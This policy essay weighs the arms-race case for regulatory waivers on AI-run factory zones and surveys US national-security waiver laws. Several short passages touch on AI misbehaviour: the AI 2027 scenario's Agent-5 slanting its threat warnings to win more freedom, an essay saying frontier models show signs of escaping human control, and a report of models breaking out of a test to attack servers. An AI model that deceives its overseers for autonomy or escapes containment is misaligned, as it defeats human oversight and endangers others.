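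*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the same trade-off: teams competing to build the first powerful AI can skimp on safety to go faster. In this model, danger can rise with the number of teams and with how badly each team wants the others not to win. More surprisingly, it also rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

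In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, as in the second table, not a prisoner's dilemma. They pointed out that the assumptions behind the race also make it dangerous, because if an AI is powerful enough to decide a war, it is hard to be confident the race's winner could control it. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses AI 2027's growth rates to justify waivers, since the speed that makes delay so damaging also makes mistakes harder to correct.

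Both tables assume that the states choose once, without seeing what the other does. In practice, a network of new factories would be hard to hide from satellites. A government could keep its rules, prepare the waivers, and use them only if the rival started building. If the government took six months to notice and respond, and capacity doubled every year, the rival would be ahead by a factor of 1.41. That is a real disadvantage, but it is smaller than the one from waiting two years, and it might never arise.

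### Growth and military power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of very fast growth. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organizations, habits and laws change slowly. Factories likewise took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, industry will double far more slowly than in AI 2027, and a two-year delay will mean falling a few percent behind.

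The zones avoid some of the causes of slow adoption. A new factory on empty land has no old layout to redesign and no managers to persuade, and the AI tells its workers what to do. But the factory still has to buy steel, transformers and chips from companies that do have old layouts and managers. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument is evidence against an economy that doubles every year, but it is little help in predicting how quickly an army could use a few unusually productive drone factories.

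Evidence from the present economy gives more support to those who doubt the growth premise. In October, the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending on AI had not produced broad efficiency gains outside information technology, especially in America, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). AI 2027 wouldn't predict such gains yet, because its industrial boom comes after superintelligence. Forethought also expects physical growth to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to be slower at first. The lack of a factory boom in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against one in 2028. But without one, officials would have to accept the growth premise on the basis of models and forecasts, before anyone had seen a factory economy double in a year.

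The claim that industrial capacity would bring decisive power also needs an argument, because both countries have nuclear weapons. A state with a quarter of its rival's drones can still deter an invasion if it can destroy the invader's cities. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance with sensors that locate submarines and tiny drones that sabotage missiles. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend more on particular inventions than on the number of factories. A government could try to develop those inventions in laboratories and a few specialized plants, which would require much narrower exemptions than a whole robot economy.

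### China's intentions

There is decent evidence that Chinese companies are racing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The chief AI scientist at another, Tencent, has called recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, "a very plain idea".

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a more personal account on his blog, which Irene Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. He keeps building it because other companies would anyway, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced models. Americans use much the same reasoning about China.

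The Communist Party's own publications give a more mixed picture. On November 16, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

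Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control and recommends building trust through cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. The essay also argues against stretching the concept of national security and putting one country's security above another's. This criticism applies to security justifications in general, though it is aimed mainly at other countries' export controls.

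The same essay never proposes slowing down. It asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to realize AI's full value for the real economy. Zhong Yan's earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), discussed OpenAI models that had broken out of a test and attacked another company's servers. Zhong concluded that people should by no means refuse to develop AI, but should govern it faster. A government secretly racing might publish the same things, so these essays are better evidence that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly than that they would accept limits.

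The US and Chinese governments also agreed on September 26 to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews. On the same day, President Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "joint guardrails". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds few details, and neither Trump's nor Bessent's statement amounts to a verified agreement.

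Trump's reason for refusing to slow down in September was that America was ahead by "a lot." The usual security argument for waiving rules is that a country would fall behind if it slowed down. Both can be true only if the lead is small compared with the delay that rules would cause, so a large lead is a reason to think the country could have some rules without falling behind.

Much of this evidence concerns superintelligence, but the zones are for factories. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If so, China may not be trying to build a superintelligence first, but it could still automate its factories as fast as possible for ordinary commercial reasons. That would make the fourth premise true, at least for industry. So evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI is only partly reassuring about a race to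 build robots.

China's speed also depends partly on America's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American AI companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. If a one-year American delay held China back by six months, the US would lose six months relative to China. With a one-year doubling time, China would gain a factor of 1.41 on the US instead of 2. This applies to AI models and perhaps to robot designs, but the effect would probably be weaker for industry, because China can't steal a finished American factory.

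### Who reports the threat

In the race ending, the generals hear about China's terrifying new weapons from Agent-5, which gains more freedom if they believe its warning. A warning is evidence of a threat only if the source would be less likely to give it when there was no threat. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the weapons exist. If an adviser would warn them 90 percent of the time when the weapons exist and 10 percent of the time when they don't, a warning should raise their estimate to 79 percent. If the adviser would warn them either way, their estimate should stay at 30 percent, however detailed the briefing is.

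Human advisers can have interests too. OpenBrain's leaders, whose company the President would have to stop, tell him not to stop while America is winning. In a biographical note in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner says he recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His confidence therefore adds little to the evidence he presents, though his stake doesn't make his argument wrong, and he may well have founded the firm because he believed it.

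Officials can reduce the problem by checking the claim through someone who doesn't gain from the answer. They might use satellite images of factories or intercepted communications, provided the AI seeking the waiver doesn't also interpret them. In AI 2027, the Americans seem to have lost that independent check by 2028. In the slowdown ending, however, Safer-3 gives honest advice and the President still chooses to race. Better information would remove one reason for mistaken waivers, but a president would still have to decide how much risk to take.

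### Whether a competitor can slow down

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, shares much of the fear behind the arms-race argument but concludes that companies need more rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants the industry to slow down, and he proposes new laws, including limits on how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI.

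Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its own security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Avery Lotz, 2026) reports the delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

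By that measure, Anthropic gave up about a tenth to a quarter of a typical American lead over China, without any promise from a competitor. This counts against the idea that nobody in a race can wait. The same delay applied to factories that doubled every year would have put a rival about 8 percent ahead.

But the actual loss may be less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Smaller-scale research also continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

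Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days in total, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait completely inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

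Small, one-sided delays are therefore possible, but nobody has yet shown that a competitor will accept a large one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

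Building permits, though, may cause delays of months instead of many years. A country that couldn't risk a decade-long pause in AI research might still be able to accept a four-month review of a factory's emissions. Lifland's argument for an international agreement therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every rule that builders find inconvenient.

### From urgency to a waiver

Even if all four premises are true, they justify waiving a particular rule only if that rule is holding up the project. If a factory's transformers take two years to arrive and its permit takes one, the company can wait for both at once, so waiving the permit saves no time.

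The government also needs to compare a waiver with a faster review. In the earlier example, a site's air permit normally takes a year, and fast-tracking cuts that to four months. If capacity doubles every year, waiting the full year would leave a rival with twice as much capacity. Fast-tracking would reduce that to 1.26 times as much, and a waiver would remove the gap. Fast-tracking therefore eliminates about three quarters of the rival's extra capacity while keeping the emission limits in force, so the security case for a waiver can be based only on the remaining 26 percent.

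Whether the time saved by waiving a rule is worth more than clean air near the factory depends on the rule and on how much of the lead is at stake. The arms-race argument can't settle this in general, because it applies equally to any rule that causes delay, whether the rule requires a pointless form or limits toxic emissions. In AI 2027, fear of China leads the American government to waive red tape, and it also leads the generals to remove human control of weapons, which a country would want to keep if it didn't trust its AI.

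## Legal powers to set rules aside for national security

A US president convinced by the arms-race argument would still need legal authority to create the zones, because presidents have no general power to suspend laws. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman argued that the armed forces couldn't do without the steel. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

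A president today would therefore have to find a suitable statute. Congress has passed several that let officials override particular rules for security reasons or in an emergency. The second Trump administration has used all six of the powers below.

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border-barrier waiver | Secretary of Homeland Security | The waiver is necessary to build border barriers and roads quickly | None |
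| Endangered Species Act exemption | Secretary of Defense, whose finding binds a committee | The exemption is necessary for reasons of national security | None stated |
| Clean Air Act exemption | President | The technology to meet the standard is not available, and the exemption is in the national security interest | Two years, renewable |
| Section 202(c) order | Secretary of Energy | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental rules, renewable |
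| National energy emergency | President | A national emergency exists | One year, renewable |
| Defense Production Act order | President, who can delegate | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it |

### The border-barrier waiver

Section 102(c) of a 1996 immigration act comes closest to what the zones would need. It permits the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive "all legal requirements" to speed up the construction of barriers and roads along the border, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border*. Congress exempted border barriers from the Endangered Species Act and NEPA in 1996, and in 2005 it let the secretary choose which other laws to waive. *History and practice of 8 U.S. Code §1103 notes, Sec. 102(c)*, a dataset on the provision, lists waivers of laws on subjects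 including environmental protection, historic preservation, procurement and religious freedom. The waiver notices usually also set aside state and local rules on the same subjects.

The secretary decides alone and without a hearing, and the waiver takes effect when it appears in the Federal Register. Opponents have 60 days to sue and can raise only constitutional claims. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan*, U.S. District Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, held that federal courts had no jurisdiction over any other kind of challenge. Another district court had considered whether earlier waivers exceeded the statute, and upheld them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Decision May Help Pave the Way*, that court found the government's broad reading of the act plausible and deferred to it.

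*DHS Waives Environmental Laws for Expedited Border Barrier Construction* reports that in October 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem used section 102(c) to waive a broad array of federal laws for barriers and roads in the Del Rio sector of Texas. Section 102(c) wouldn't cover a robot factory there, because a factory is neither a barrier nor a road. The waiver is also meant to speed up construction, while a zone would need exemptions for as long as its factories ran. A president who wanted the zones couldn't use section 102(c), but could copy its wording into a new bill.

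### The Endangered Species Act exemption

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorize anything that would jeopardize a listed species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, can grant exemptions. Normally it must first hold a hearing, find that there is no reasonable alternative, and get five votes. But the committee must grant any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds "necessary for reasons of national security". The act doesn't define those reasons or specify what the finding should contain, as the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) points out.

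The Secretary of Defense made the first request for an exemption on national-security grounds in March 2026, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal scientists had concluded that the drilling program would probably jeopardize the Rice's whale, mainly because ships would hit the whales. Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* reports that about 51 remain. The committee voted unanimously for the exemption, and its members generally thought they had no discretion to refuse.

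The scientists had proposed a way for the drilling to continue, using technology to help ships avoid the whales. The secretary was concerned that environmental groups might persuade a court to throw out the scientists' opinion, which would disrupt production. So the government used the exemption to prevent a delay that hadn't happened yet. An official who wanted to protect an AI-run zone from lawsuits could make the same argument before anyone had sued.

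On June 25, a federal court dismissed one of the cases about the scientists' opinion because the exemption had left nothing to decide, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. Challenges to the exemption itself are continuing, and Bloomberg Law counts eight. The U.S. government (2026) argues that only the federal appeals courts can hear them. The plaintiffs in one case say an exemption must cover a definite agency action, not unspecified future activities. If they win, a president might be able to exempt particular federal approvals for a zone, but not everything an AI might later decide to build there.

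Even if the government wins, the exemption removes only duties under the Endangered Species Act. It would do little for a private factory on ordinary farmland that needed no federal money or permit.

### The Clean Air Act exemption

Under section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt industrial plants from standards for hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury. No president did so before 2025. That year, Trump exempted more than 180 facilities in six industries, according to *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, a Just Security article by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions.

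The EPA invited companies to apply by email for exemptions. For the ProPublica investigation *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of those emails and found exempted facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of one.

The president must determine that the technology to meet the standard is not available, but he seems to have applied this condition loosely. In October 2025, the EPA concluded that coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, would not have significant immediate trouble complying with their new standards. Six weeks later, Trump determined that the technology didn't exist in a commercially viable form and exempted the whole industry. The Just Security article adds that some exempted power plants had reported emissions data showing they could already comply. The article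 is a plaintiff's account, but the coke oven exemption is hard to reconcile with the EPA's own finding.

The exemptions remain in force while the lawsuits continue. In January 2026, the administration asked a judge to dismiss the case about chemical plants, according to Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al*. It argued that the court couldn't review the exemptions and that the groups suing had not shown harm from every exempted plant.

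A zone could use this power to exempt its dirtiest factories only from the standards for hazardous pollutants, so they would still need their other air permits. The required finding that suitable technology is unavailable would also be harder to justify for a new zone. The owner of a 50-year-old smelter can claim that nobody sells equipment that would fit, but a zone in the scenario has superintelligent engineers who design everything from scratch.

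### Emergency orders for power plants

States normally decide which power plants may open and close. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy temporarily override them and order a plant to run. According to Utility Dive, past orders generally followed extreme weather and often allowed a plant to exceed its emission limits.

The second Trump administration has instead used section 202(c) to keep old plants from retiring. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, eight days before the plant was due to close. State regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the closure and the replacement power. When the order expired after 90 days, the department issued another. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) again cites a shortage of electricity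 and power plants in parts of the Midwest as the reason. By early 2026, the department had similar orders in force for six plants and had let none lapse.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on September 11 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the first Campbell order was unlawful. Judge Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the federal government rather than the states. She described the power as a last resort for short-term crises, not a substitute for the states' long-term planning. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's warning that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions".

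Two months later the department issued a seventh order for the same plant. Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). A coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

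Section 202(c) could help supply a factory with power, though it can't authorize the factory itself. The statute lists "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" among the possible causes of an emergency, and a zone that doubled in size every year would produce such an increase. The government would then be relying on an emergency it had created by opening the zone. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the government would also have to explain why the states and their utilities couldn't respond.

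### The national energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Under the National Emergencies Act, the declaration lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes, but he has to specify which ones he is using. The declaration doesn't suspend any law by itself. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency early, but the president can veto it, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

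Trump's order told agencies to use whatever lawful emergency authority they had to speed up energy projects, including emergency procedures for wetland permits and species consultations. It covers oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other sources, but not wind or solar. The Interior Department responded by cutting its environmental assessments to about 14 days. In May 2025, it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah on that schedule.

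That is fast-tracking, because the department still had to study the uranium mine, though it is unclear whether two weeks is long enough to do so properly. Washington and 14 other states sued over the emergency declaration that month, arguing that no emergency existed.

The mine's approval is probably the best evidence that a president can get quick results without a waiver. But an energy emergency helps with power plants, fuel and minerals, not the factories that use them. Trump could declare another emergency about AI or robotics, and courts would be reluctant to second-guess the declaration itself, but he would still need a statute that grants emergency power over factory permits.

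### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. The president can use it to make companies fill defense orders first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In March 2020, Trump invoked it to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. The company, which had already been preparing to make them, delivered 30,000 by early September.

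This would probably be very useful to a zone. If a transformer normally takes two years to arrive, a priority order could move the zone to the front of the queue, although another customer would then wait longer. But the act gives the government power over suppliers and doesn't exempt a factory from its permits.

Section 707 is the nearest thing to a waiver in the act. It protects companies from damages or penalties for actions that result from obeying an order. Suppose the government ordered a company to make 100,000 robots by June, and the company exceeded an emission limit in the process. The company might claim protection, but the claim would be weak if the company could have filled the order without exceeding the limit.

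The act once also let the government requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress must regularly renew most of the powers that remain. The act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. So a president who built the zones around this act would need Congress to keep renewing it.

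In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President uses the act to close OpenBrain's rivals and give OpenBrain most of their computing power. This is more plausible than it may sound, because the act lets the president allocate facilities, which include data centers, and services, which include computing. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and advanced AI chips might well qualify. Taking ownership of the data centers would be harder, because the president no longer has the requisition power. The act also doesn't plainly let him abolish a competitor, though he could get much the same result by allocating its computers to someone else.

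In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models or face penalties that could include compulsion under the Defense Production Act (ExoBrain, 2026). In both this case and AI 2027's example, the government would use the act to make companies do something. The zones would require a different kind of power, one that lets the government free companies from obligations.

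### How courts review security claims

How closely a judge can examine a security claim depends largely on how Congress worded the power. For border waivers, Congress ruled out almost every challenge. Under the Endangered Species Act, appeals courts can review exemptions, but the Act doesn't define national security. The D.C. Circuit had more guidance from the statute in the Campbell case, because the Federal Power Act lists what can cause an emergency and is part of a system that leaves the regulation of power plants mostly to the states.

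In the Clean Air Act cases, the Justice Department argues that once the president says he has determined that both conditions hold, no court can review that determination, even if it is irrational. The environmental groups reply that this would make the conditions meaningless, since a president could satisfy them just by saying they were met. The groups seem right to the extent that Congress must have meant something by requiring that the technology be unavailable. But they can't use the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions, because the president isn't an agency. They are relying on an older doctrine against official acts that are *ultra vires*, or beyond the official's legal powers, which typically requires a clear violation.

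Judges don't always defer to the government when it cites national security. The Trump administration has also cited national security to stop construction, and some judges doubted its good faith in halting offshore wind farms, according to Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*. Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful* reports that an Oregon judge separately halted the Defense Department's freeze on wind projects. That ruling is weaker evidence of skepticism because it concerned missed review deadlines, not whether the projects endangered anyone.

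For a government in a race, the timing of a ruling may matter more than the result. A court ruled the first Campbell order unlawful almost 16 months after it was issued and more than a year after it expired. If a zone's capacity doubled every year, it would grow to about 2.5 times its original size in 16 months. A president could therefore get much of what he wanted from an unlawful waiver, unless a judge blocked it at the start.

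The companies in the zone would be taking a bigger risk. If a court later struck down the exemption, they could own factories without valid permits and owe penalties for every day of operation. Investors with trillions of dollars at stake would probably want a firmer legal basis than a presidential proclamation.

### What Congress would have to add

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, came close to proposing AI-run zones in its early 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan. It called for "Special Compute Zones" on federal land, with AI computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It also wanted national security exemptions under the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and NEPA. It gave the same reason as in the story, that competition with China made second place unacceptable.

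The foundation's list would do less for private factories than it appears to. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act provisions it cites concern facilities belonging to federal agencies, and the NEPA rule only allowed different arrangements for a review in an emergency. The foundation also suggested a military construction law that lets the Secretary of Defense build "without regard to any other provision of law" after certain emergency declarations. The wording is broad, but the law applies to military projects that support the use of the armed forces. It might cover a secure data center for the Pentagon, but almost certainly not a network of factories that sold cars and robots to the public.

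If a president used every power in the table for a privately owned zone on farmland, he might exempt its factories from hazardous-pollutant standards for two years and its federal approvals from species protections. He could also give it priority for steel and transformers, and keep old coal plants running nearby. The builders would still need state air and water permits, county zoning approval and building permits. They would also have to obey wage and hour laws, which the national-defense exemption in workplace-safety law doesn't cover.

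No existing power or combination of powers waives all permitting and labor law for an industrial area, so Congress would have to create one. It could model the new power on the border waiver, but it would need to replace "barriers and roads" with factories in designated places and cover their operation as well as their construction. The new waiver could also cover state and local law, which Congress can generally override when it regulates commerce. A court might object that Congress had handed over too much of its power. District judges rejected that objection to the border waiver, but that waiver serves one narrow purpose. A law that let an official suspend any rule for any factory in a zone would be much easier to challenge.

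Congress can move quickly when it wants to, though it may be slow and divided, as AI 2027 assumes. The 2005 border waiver was part of the REAL ID Act, which its sponsors attached to an emergency bill that paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Senate passed the package 100–0. Congress set no expiry date on the waiver, and the Secretary of Homeland Security was still using it 20 years later.

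## US orders to fast-track data center permits since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and a think tank researcher each asked the US government to make AI data centers easier to build, and two of them wanted special zones. That July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal reviews for large AI projects anywhere in the country.

### Three proposals

OpenAI's *AI in America*, a set of policy recommendations from January 2025, called for "AI Economic Zones". Local, state and federal governments would create these zones with industry to greatly speed up permits for new infrastructure such as solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. The proposal is one sentence long, and OpenAI didn't specify any law to change.

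Its argument about China was mainly financial. It said investors had an estimated $175 billion available for AI projects, and that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States didn't attract it. That is a weaker claim than the one in AI 2027, where officials fear a decisive military defeat. The financial argument is a reason for the United States to attract more construction than its competitors, perhaps through cheaper power or faster permits, but it doesn't show that any particular rule must be removed.

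Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, went much further in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. He wanted regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with a presidential "czar" to choose the locations. Good candidates, in his view, included federal land, where local control is limited, and the sites of coal plants about to retire. The Foundation for American Innovation also used the name "special compute zones" in its comments to the government.

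Inside the zones, the government would use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for gas turbines and transformers, and would invoke the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. Fist also thought the government could use a "without regard" clause in the Defense Production Act to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities, which would be an ambitious use of a law that mainly gives the government power over suppliers. Of the three proposals, this is the closest to AI 2027, because it combines a bounded area with real waivers and a security justification.

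In return, Fist wanted every company in a zone to meet the same security requirements. He argued that American AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers may fall behind its competitors. With shared requirements, no company in the zone would fall behind the others by meeting them. The government would also test the data centers' defenses, help screen staff with access to sensitive hardware, and protect chip shipments from tampering. AI 2027 supports his concern, since China stays close in the scenario partly by stealing OpenBrain's model. Building data centers faster does less for an American lead if a rival can copy the models developed in them.

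Anthropic published the most detailed of the proposals, *Build AI in America*, in July 2025. It estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, and that training a single leading model would take a 5-gigawatt data center. Since such a data center might take two years to build, the company would need its permits by 2026.

Anthropic's main idea was to build data centers on Defense or Energy Department land, which avoids state and local zoning but requires a NEPA review. Anthropic considered this a very good trade, because the federal government can decide how quickly to finish its own reviews but has little power to hurry a county. To speed up the reviews, it suggested a "programmatic" review, in which an agency studies the general effects of AI data centers before anyone has chosen a site, and later reviews reuse the findings. It also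 wanted national security exemptions in agencies' NEPA rules to allow faster reviews, and a narrow exemption from Congress that would waive the review for data centers on federal sites.

The comparison with China is central to Anthropic's case. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, and its construction permits typically take three to six months. If American permits took two years and Chinese ones six months, China could start building 18 months earlier. That head start would put China ahead by a factor of 2.8 if capacity doubled every year, but by only 5 percent if it doubled every 20 years. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the United States should not adopt China's approach, because Chinese officials often skirt environmental reviews or don't enforce the rules.

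OpenAI and Anthropic both need data centers, so they would benefit from the permits they requested. All three proposals are narrower than AI 2027's zones. They cover computing and the power for it, not factories in general, and none would have an AI plan production or instruct workers.

### Which projects qualify under Order 14318

Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. Its text, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with a promise of bold industrial plans to extend the US lead in technologies essential to national security, prosperity and science. It doesn't mention China or declare an emergency.

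The order covers two kinds of projects. A Data Center Project is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A Covered Component Project is infrastructure that such data centers depend on, or a factory that mainly makes parts for them, including chips, transformers, turbines and network equipment. Either kind becomes a Qualifying Project if it meets one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
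- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- It "protects national security".
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The national security test has no minimum size, but this makes little difference for data centers. The definition excludes those of 100 megawatts or less, and larger ones should pass the second test anyway. A 50-megawatt data center isn't covered, however important it is, unless it counts as a component of something larger.

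The national security test matters more for factories. An $80 million transformer plant that draws 10 megawatts, for example, would fall below the order's investment and power thresholds, so it could qualify only by protecting national security or by persuading one of the secretaries to designate it. The order doesn't define protecting national security or specify who decides whether a project does so. The test is looser than the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act, but qualifying under the order is worth much less, since it brings only faster procedures and possibly some money.

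### What the order changes

The order requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up financial support for Qualifying Projects. This support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy what a project produces. The rest of the order is mostly about permits. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* summarizes that part as using available authorities to fast-track permits.

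Section 5 of the order gave agencies 10 days to list their existing categorical exclusions that might help Qualifying Projects. It then requires the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates how agencies apply NEPA, to work with them on new ones. Like the law, the order limits these to actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, but it lets each agency rely on "any sufficient basis" for concluding that an action meets that standard.

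The same section narrows when federal funding triggers a NEPA review. NEPA already excludes loans and similar aid if the agency has no substantial control over how the recipient uses the money. Under the order, an agency is presumed to lack that control when federal aid is less than 50 percent of a project's cost. A $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data center on private land would therefore presumably not trigger a review. If the company also needed a federal permit to fill a wetland, that permit could still trigger one.

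The order's presumption about cost share is the part most like a waiver, because a project with a lot of public money may never get an environmental study. Legally, though, it is an interpretation of where NEPA applies. The federal share of the cost is also a poor measure of federal control. An agency that lent 30 percent of the cost could insist on approving every building, and a court might well decide that such a loan was a major federal action despite the order's presumption.

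Section 6 of the order uses FAST-41, part of a 2015 transportation law that created a federal Permitting Council to coordinate reviews of big infrastructure projects. The council can publish a Qualifying Project's review schedule on a public dashboard and then try to make it a "covered project", which is entitled to a comprehensive timetable for all its federal permits. Compute Law Blog's *Federal environmental review and wetlands for AI data center sites* notes that FAST-41 doesn't change any environmental standard. The order also lets the council decline a project.

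Under Section 7, the EPA must speed up permits by revising its rules on air, water, toxic chemicals and contaminated land. It must also identify polluted former industrial sites that data centers could reuse.

Section 8 covers species and wetlands. After the Interior and Energy Departments identify federal sites for data centers, agencies are to hold a single "programmatic" consultation on the common construction activities they expect over the next 10 years. Wildlife officials could then assess clearing, grading and road building together instead of starting again at every site. The ban on jeopardizing a listed species still applies, whereas the exemption for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico lifts it. As of May 2026, no agency had publicly reported completing such a consultation, according to Compute Law Blog. Section 8 also gave the Army 180 days to review its general permits for filling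 wetlands.

The order ends with a section on leasing federal land, followed by standard clauses that limit its force. Agencies must follow applicable law, and nobody can sue to enforce the order, so a developer can't use it to force a slow agency to act. Neighbors who object to a project would normally challenge the permit or the agency's new rule rather than the order.

### The conditions in Order 14141

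Order 14318 also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025. Reuters' *Biden signs executive order to boost AI data center power* (2025) describes the order's plan to lease Defense and Energy Department sites for gigawatt-scale data centers and new clean power plants.

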